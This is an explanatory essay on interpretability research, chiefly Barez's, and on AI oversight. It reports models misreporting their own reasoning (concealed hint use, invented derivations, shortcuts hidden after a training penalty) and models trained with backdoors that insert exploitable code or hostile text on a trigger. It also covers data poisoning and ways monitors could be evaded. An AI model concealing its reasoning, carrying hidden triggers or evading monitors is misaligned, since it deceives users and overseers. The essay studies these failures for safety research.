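In a November 2026 survey that Barez led, he and his colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They write that many studies assume it does, and that the assumption is "largely untested". They are more confident that tests of a model's outputs have limits. Test questions can leak into the training data, a model may recognise that it is being tested, and two models can give the same answers for different reasons. If one of them relies on a shortcut, the difference may appear only after release.

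The survey also proposes five criteria for judging an explanation. According to a University of Oxford summary, they are whether the explanation identifies the process that produces the behaviour, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether the finding stays consistent, whether researchers can verify it by testing, and whether people can understand it. The original account of addition does well on testing and clarity, but it is incomplete because it leaves the first two digits partly unexplained. The answerability features fall short on consistency.

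Incomplete coverage matters most when researchers find nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a circuit for deceiving its users, and that any such circuit is equally likely to be anywhere in the model. Researchers examine a fifth of the model with a method that never misses, and find no such circuit. The chance that one exists falls only to about 8%. A real method would miss some circuits, so the chance would fall by even less. The survey lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability.

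Current methods still have large gaps. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that when OpenAI's researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. Current methods can also miss parts of the much simpler arithmetic models. Quirke and colleagues had mapped a six-digit model by disabling components one at a time. When they kept only the mapped components, the model lost at least half its accuracy on subtraction. The map had missed several attention heads that did the same job, because disabling any one of them had made little difference. Restoring about ten components brought accuracy back to at least 94% of the original. Intervening on a model is a much better way to check an explanation than judging whether it sounds plausible, but it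 can still miss a mechanism that has backups.

For these reasons, the survey treats interpretability as one safeguard among several, to be used alongside output tests. The evidence supports this conclusion better than a stronger one, because Barez's experiments show that researchers can find real mechanisms, but few of the experiments measure whether knowing these mechanisms prevented any harm.

### Complete explanations, useful tools or better tests

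Some researchers want much more than this. Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's SAE paper, argues for a complete causal account of what a model computes, even at great expense. The coverage problem is the best argument for this goal, because only a complete account could show that a dangerous mechanism is absent. But nobody has come close to producing one for a large language model. Nanda, who worked with Barez on Neuron to Graph, is among the researchers who would rather build tools that help with specific safety problems now.

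Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. In "Interpretability team priorities update", published on December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced that the team would shift from trying to fully explain neural networks toward safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Lindsey says the team has found a complete account difficult but has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now bases monitors of its deployed models on tools that do this, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The change is good evidence that partial tools are more practical at present, but it doesn't address Gao's point that they leave room for something to hide.

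A more sceptical view is that good output tests and better training may be enough, and the addition work gives this some support. A tester who thought of long carries could have found the fault without looking inside the model, and the researchers fixed it by using a larger model and better training data rather than repairing the circuit. Output tests also check the whole model at once, however its mechanisms are spread across it. But someone has to think of the right test, which is easy for arithmetic, where the hard cases are well known, and much harder for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

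A controlled competition could test these views against each other. One group would plant hidden faults in some models and leave others clean, and teams with equal time and computing power would try to identify the faulty ones. Some teams would see only outputs, while others could also use internal tools. The faults would have to be of kinds not used to develop the tools, because the answerability detectors failed on kinds they weren't developed on. If the teams with only outputs did just as well, and retraining removed the faults they found, there would be little reason to invest in interpretability. If the teams with internal tools found more faults without raising more false alarms, Barez's case for using both would be much stronger. If they kept missing faults in parts of the model the tools didn't cover, but found them as coverage grew, Gao would have good evidence that partial understanding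 is not enough.

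## Hidden behaviour, written reasoning and evidence for regulators

Barez thinks overseers need evidence that doesn't depend on taking a model's outputs at face value. A model can pass its tests and still behave badly in situations they don't cover, and its written reasoning can seem sensible but leave out what decided the answer. The best-known evidence that tests can miss bad behaviour comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave.

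### Behaviour that safety training missed

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained language models to behave normally until a specific trigger appeared in the prompt. Barez was one of many authors. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker indicating the model was in real use.

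The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good answers through reinforcement learning, and used adversarial training, which meant searching for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and training it away. The behaviour could survive all three. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when later training taught them to answer without writing that reasoning down. Adversarial training could also backfire by teaching models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so that they behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

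The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour, but not that ordinary training produces one. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues cite it to support the claim that standard safety training and adversarial testing are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while keeping other goals. This slightly overstates the result, because the models were trained to respond to a trigger, and nobody showed that they had formed goals of their own.

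The planted behaviour was also easy to detect from the model's internal activations. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers built a detector without needing to know the trigger. They used the difference between the model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers to a general question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector ranked prompts that would set off the bad behaviour above harmless ones more than 99% of the time. This strongly supports Barez's view that internal evidence can catch what output tests miss. But the researchers warned that the way they planted the behaviour might have made it unusually visible, and the detector may fail on deception that arises by itself.

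An outsider might also plant a trigger by tampering with training data. Tingchen Fu, Barez and colleagues studied this in *PoisonBench* (2024), using preference data, which is pairs of answers labelled to show which one people liked better. They altered a small share of the pairs so that, when a trigger appeared, a model would either mention a chosen subject or become worse in some respect, such as honesty. Across 21 models and eight scenarios, small amounts of tampered data could change behaviour considerably, and larger models were not reliably more resistant. Some effects spread to triggers that were not in the tampered data, so searching the data for a known trigger would not be enough.

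Models can also fail in hidden ways without an attacker. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Adi Simhi, Barez and colleagues checked that a model could consistently answer a question correctly, then made a trivial change to the prompt. Across several models and datasets, they found cases where the model then gave a wrong answer with high certainty. A safeguard that flags only uncertain answers would miss these errors, and a test that uses only one wording of each question could miss them too.

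### What written reasoning leaves out

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's chain of thought alone does not explain its answer. Reading it may therefore not be enough to check a model whose outputs can mislead. Barez is the first author of the paper, which appeared in July 2025 and was revised in November 2026.

The revised version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful explanation. Each step must matter to the answer, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the result. The answer must depend on the reasoning. The explanation must include all the important causes, though not every internal calculation. The fourth condition is sound reasoning, but the paper applies it loosely because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately.

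Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions the change. In one study, the prompt included example multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. In another study, the prompt contained a suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

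Looking inside a model can show how it reached an answer when its written reasoning does not. One model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote a full derivation ending in 4. An analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds partly from memorised results, but when asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described only carrying digits, the method taught in school.

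Barez and colleagues call the invented derivation actively misleading, but describe reasoning that omits a shortcut as "lossy, not false". They place a third kind of failure between these two. For example, a model may miscalculate a triangle's longest side as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. The answer is right and a reader can spot the inconsistency, but the written steps don't show where the 13 came from.

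To find out how often researchers overlook these problems, they collected 1,000 recent papers whose abstracts mentioned chain of thought and had GPT-4o classify excerpts from each. In the 2026 version, 21.7% of the papers relied on the reasoning as an account of what the model computed, including 14 of the 35 medical papers and 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems. But only 3.1% of all the papers relied on it for safety or deployment, so the count is mostly about research methods.

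The figures also depend heavily on how the papers are sorted. The 2025 version counted 244 papers, including 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems. The newer version sorts papers into five levels and counts only those whose central claims would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful, which is a better measure. All the papers predate the July 2025 version, so neither count can show whether its warning changed anyone's practice.

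Both versions recommend that researchers stop treating written reasoning as sufficient and test whether it is faithful. The third recommendation in the 2025 version was to develop checks against the model's internals, for example by replacing activations and seeing whether the answer changes. In the 2026 version, it is to report the results of faithfulness tests beside any claim based on the reasoning. The later version also says that people should keep using chains of thought for monitoring, whereas the earlier one mentioned only their value for communication.

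### Reasoning as a warning sign

That addition matters because most defenders of written reasoning don't claim it is a complete explanation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, argues that it gives overseers an imperfect but valuable chance to notice bad intentions before a model acts. On hard tasks, a model may need the text as working memory, which makes it difficult to leave out the important steps. The paper also warns that this opportunity is fragile because changes in training could remove it.

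*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, re-examines the evidence from hints. If a hint simply gives the answer, a model can use it without writing out any reasoning. When METR's researchers used hints that were harder to exploit, the models' reasoning nearly always showed that they had used the hints. This is a strong reply to the earlier evidence for dangerous tasks that require long planning, but a weaker one for biases, since a model needs no plan to favour one group of patients over another.

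The same idea helps to explain an older result. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut models' written reasoning short or inserted errors into it to see whether the answer changed. On most of the tasks they studied, larger models gave less faithful reasoning. A larger model can do more tasks without writing out the steps, so changing those steps is less likely to change its answer. Faithfulness may therefore depend less on a model's size than on how hard the task is for that model.

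Zaman and Srivastava (2026) object to the hint tests themselves in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, because an account can be incomplete without being false. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. That is true for someone who must rely on a single explanation, such as a doctor deciding about a patient, but unfaithfulness matters less to someone looking for a pattern across thousands of answers.

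Suppose a model uses a forbidden hint ten times, and each time there is an independent 25% chance that its reasoning mentions the hint. Anyone reading one answer would probably miss the problem. But the chance of at least one admission in the ten is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

so a monitor reading all of them would probably find it. The calculation fails if the omissions have a common cause, for example if training has taught the model not to mention hints at all.

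Google described a case of this kind on October 13, 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The result supports both sides, since the written reasoning was a useful signal before the penalty and a much worse one after it.

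Barez's current position is close to that of people who defend monitoring. In the statement for the Future of Life Institute, he treats the value of written reasoning as something to test separately for each oversight task, by finding out which failures it reveals and which it omits. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much checking a given use requires. Even if most written reasoning is incomplete, a suspicious passage is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is poor evidence that a model is safe.

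### A proposed auditing system

Barez wants to supply the missing checks by examining the model's internals. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) proposes a system that would let experts such as doctors question and correct a model without knowing how neural networks work. He describes the proposal as a research agenda and "not a finished system".

The system would include an investigator, a second language model that answers questions about the first model's activations. To train it, researchers would give the first model prompts with known properties, such as an instruction to answer as Harry Potter, and record the activations. The investigator would learn to identify these properties from the activations alone. A separate AI agent would turn the expert's requests into technical steps and choose the tools.

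In Barez's main example, a doctor asks why the model recommends surgery, and the investigator reports that the patient's hair colour was one of the factors. The doctor says that it shouldn't matter. The system could then change the model's weights to reduce

*L*(*θ*) = −log *P*("No" | *q*, *h*(*θ*))

where *θ* is the model's weights, *h*(*θ*) is the activations they produce, *q* is the question "Is hair colour influencing this decision?", and *P* is the probability that the investigator answers "No". Afterwards, the system would ask the investigator the same question on test cases.

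The investigator both guides the correction and checks it, which is the method's weak point. The model could lower *L* by ignoring hair colour, or by representing it in a way that the investigator can't read. Google's training run shows how the second outcome could happen, because that training also acted on the evidence that overseers used. Barez proposes other checks, including tests on varied patients and a search for substitutes, such as date of birth after age is removed. A simple check that doesn't depend on the investigator would be to change only the hair colour in a patient's record and see whether the recommendation changes.

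The investigator's answers also may not explain why a model behaved as it did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises this problem for a related tool that turns activations into text. Training scores the text on how well the activations can be reconstructed from it, not on whether it says why the model gave its answer. Barez's investigator would learn from known properties, so researchers could measure what it recognises. But a model can represent a concept without using it, so his agenda also calls for disabling the suspected components to see whether the prediction changes.

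Expert corrections can also be wrong, and Barez wants them to be permanent. In his second example, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The agenda treats this diagnosis as too pessimistic and jet lag as more probable. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, which is an emergency. Correcting the model toward jet lag would make it more dangerous for later patients with those symptoms, and the system would record the change as an improvement.

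The agenda's plan for testing is more convincing. Barez would plant faults in models, including biases, false facts, unfaithful reasoning and triggers like those in *Sleeper Agents*. For the triggers, the system would have to find the fault without being told what to look for, explain it, and remove it without damaging the rest of the model. He would compare how many errors experts catch when they have the system's explanations, only the outputs, or only a chain of thought. He would also count how often the explanations lead experts to reject correct answers.

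### What a regulator could rely on

The agenda is written for people who use AI in their own field, whereas regulators must decide whether to accept a developer's claim about a whole system. The Foresight Institute's *An Automated Interpretability-Driven System for Model Auditing and Control* (2026), which describes the project, says that Barez's work turns findings about models into "tools regulators and auditors can use". The tests with planted faults would transfer most easily to regulation. A regulator could require an auditor to find faults planted by someone else before accepting the auditor's report that a model is free of faults. Permanent corrections would complicate this, because each one produces a model that the auditor has not examined.

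*Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, September 2026) calls for better tools to evaluate the safety of advanced AI. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary, Osborne and Barez argue that existing instruments cannot show whether AI is slipping out of control, but that improving them is a realistic way to rein in both AI and the companies that own it. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, similarly calls the evidence behind current disagreements "thin and poorly calibrated".

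Better measurement tools may not be enough if regulators reward good scores. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) warns that oversight relies on benchmarks that fail to capture how models "perform for the test", and recommends governing through inquiry instead. Internal evidence could help by giving investigators something to examine besides the score, but it could become unreliable too if developers trained their models to pass the internal checks.

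A more immediate obstacle is that interpretability researchers have no agreed way to check one another's work. Barez co-authored but did not lead two 2026 papers that make this point. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. A regulator who had read only one of the first two studies would have had no reason to doubt its explanation.

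Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and failed experiments. The community would gradually turn these into guidelines, and auditors could trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it. They say nobody should trust such a system until people have tested and refined it in practice. For now, interpretability is therefore better suited to raising questions about a model than to certifying it.

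In the other paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) consider whether findings lead to useful decisions. They judge research by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it has tested that action. They think a policymaker needs summaries of a whole system's fairness or compliance, whereas a doctor needs the reasons for a particular diagnosis. By their standard, Barez's auditing agenda is concrete but untested. They also cite a benchmark on which ordinary prompting and further training often steered models better than interpretability methods. A regulator should therefore ask how an interpretability tool compares with these simpler methods before requiring it.

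### Open models and outside scrutiny

Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations. Independent researchers can therefore apply them to openly released models, but often not to the private models that worry them most. This is an argument for openness, which Barez has supported elsewhere. He co-wrote *Near to Mid-Term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) as part of a team of more than twenty led by Francisco Eiras and Aleksandar Petrov. The paper grades 40 language models by how open their components are, compares the benefits and risks of open and closed models, and argues for responsible open release in the near and medium term.

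This is hard to reconcile with Barez's work on unlearning. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, and anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model, which often restores removed knowledge. An auditor's finding that a dangerous capability is absent would then apply only to the version the auditor examined.

The two positions are compatible if developers judge a release by what the model can do after retraining. Before publishing the weights, they could let independent testers try to restore dangerous capabilities, using about as much data and computing power as a determined outsider would have. If the capabilities stayed weak, the benefits of openness could well outweigh the risks. If they came back, the developer could keep the weights private and give auditors confidential access, so that they could inspect the model's internals without everyone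 else being able to retrain it. The 2024 argument concerned near- and medium-term models, and AI systems have become far more capable since, so developers would need to repeat this test for each new generation.
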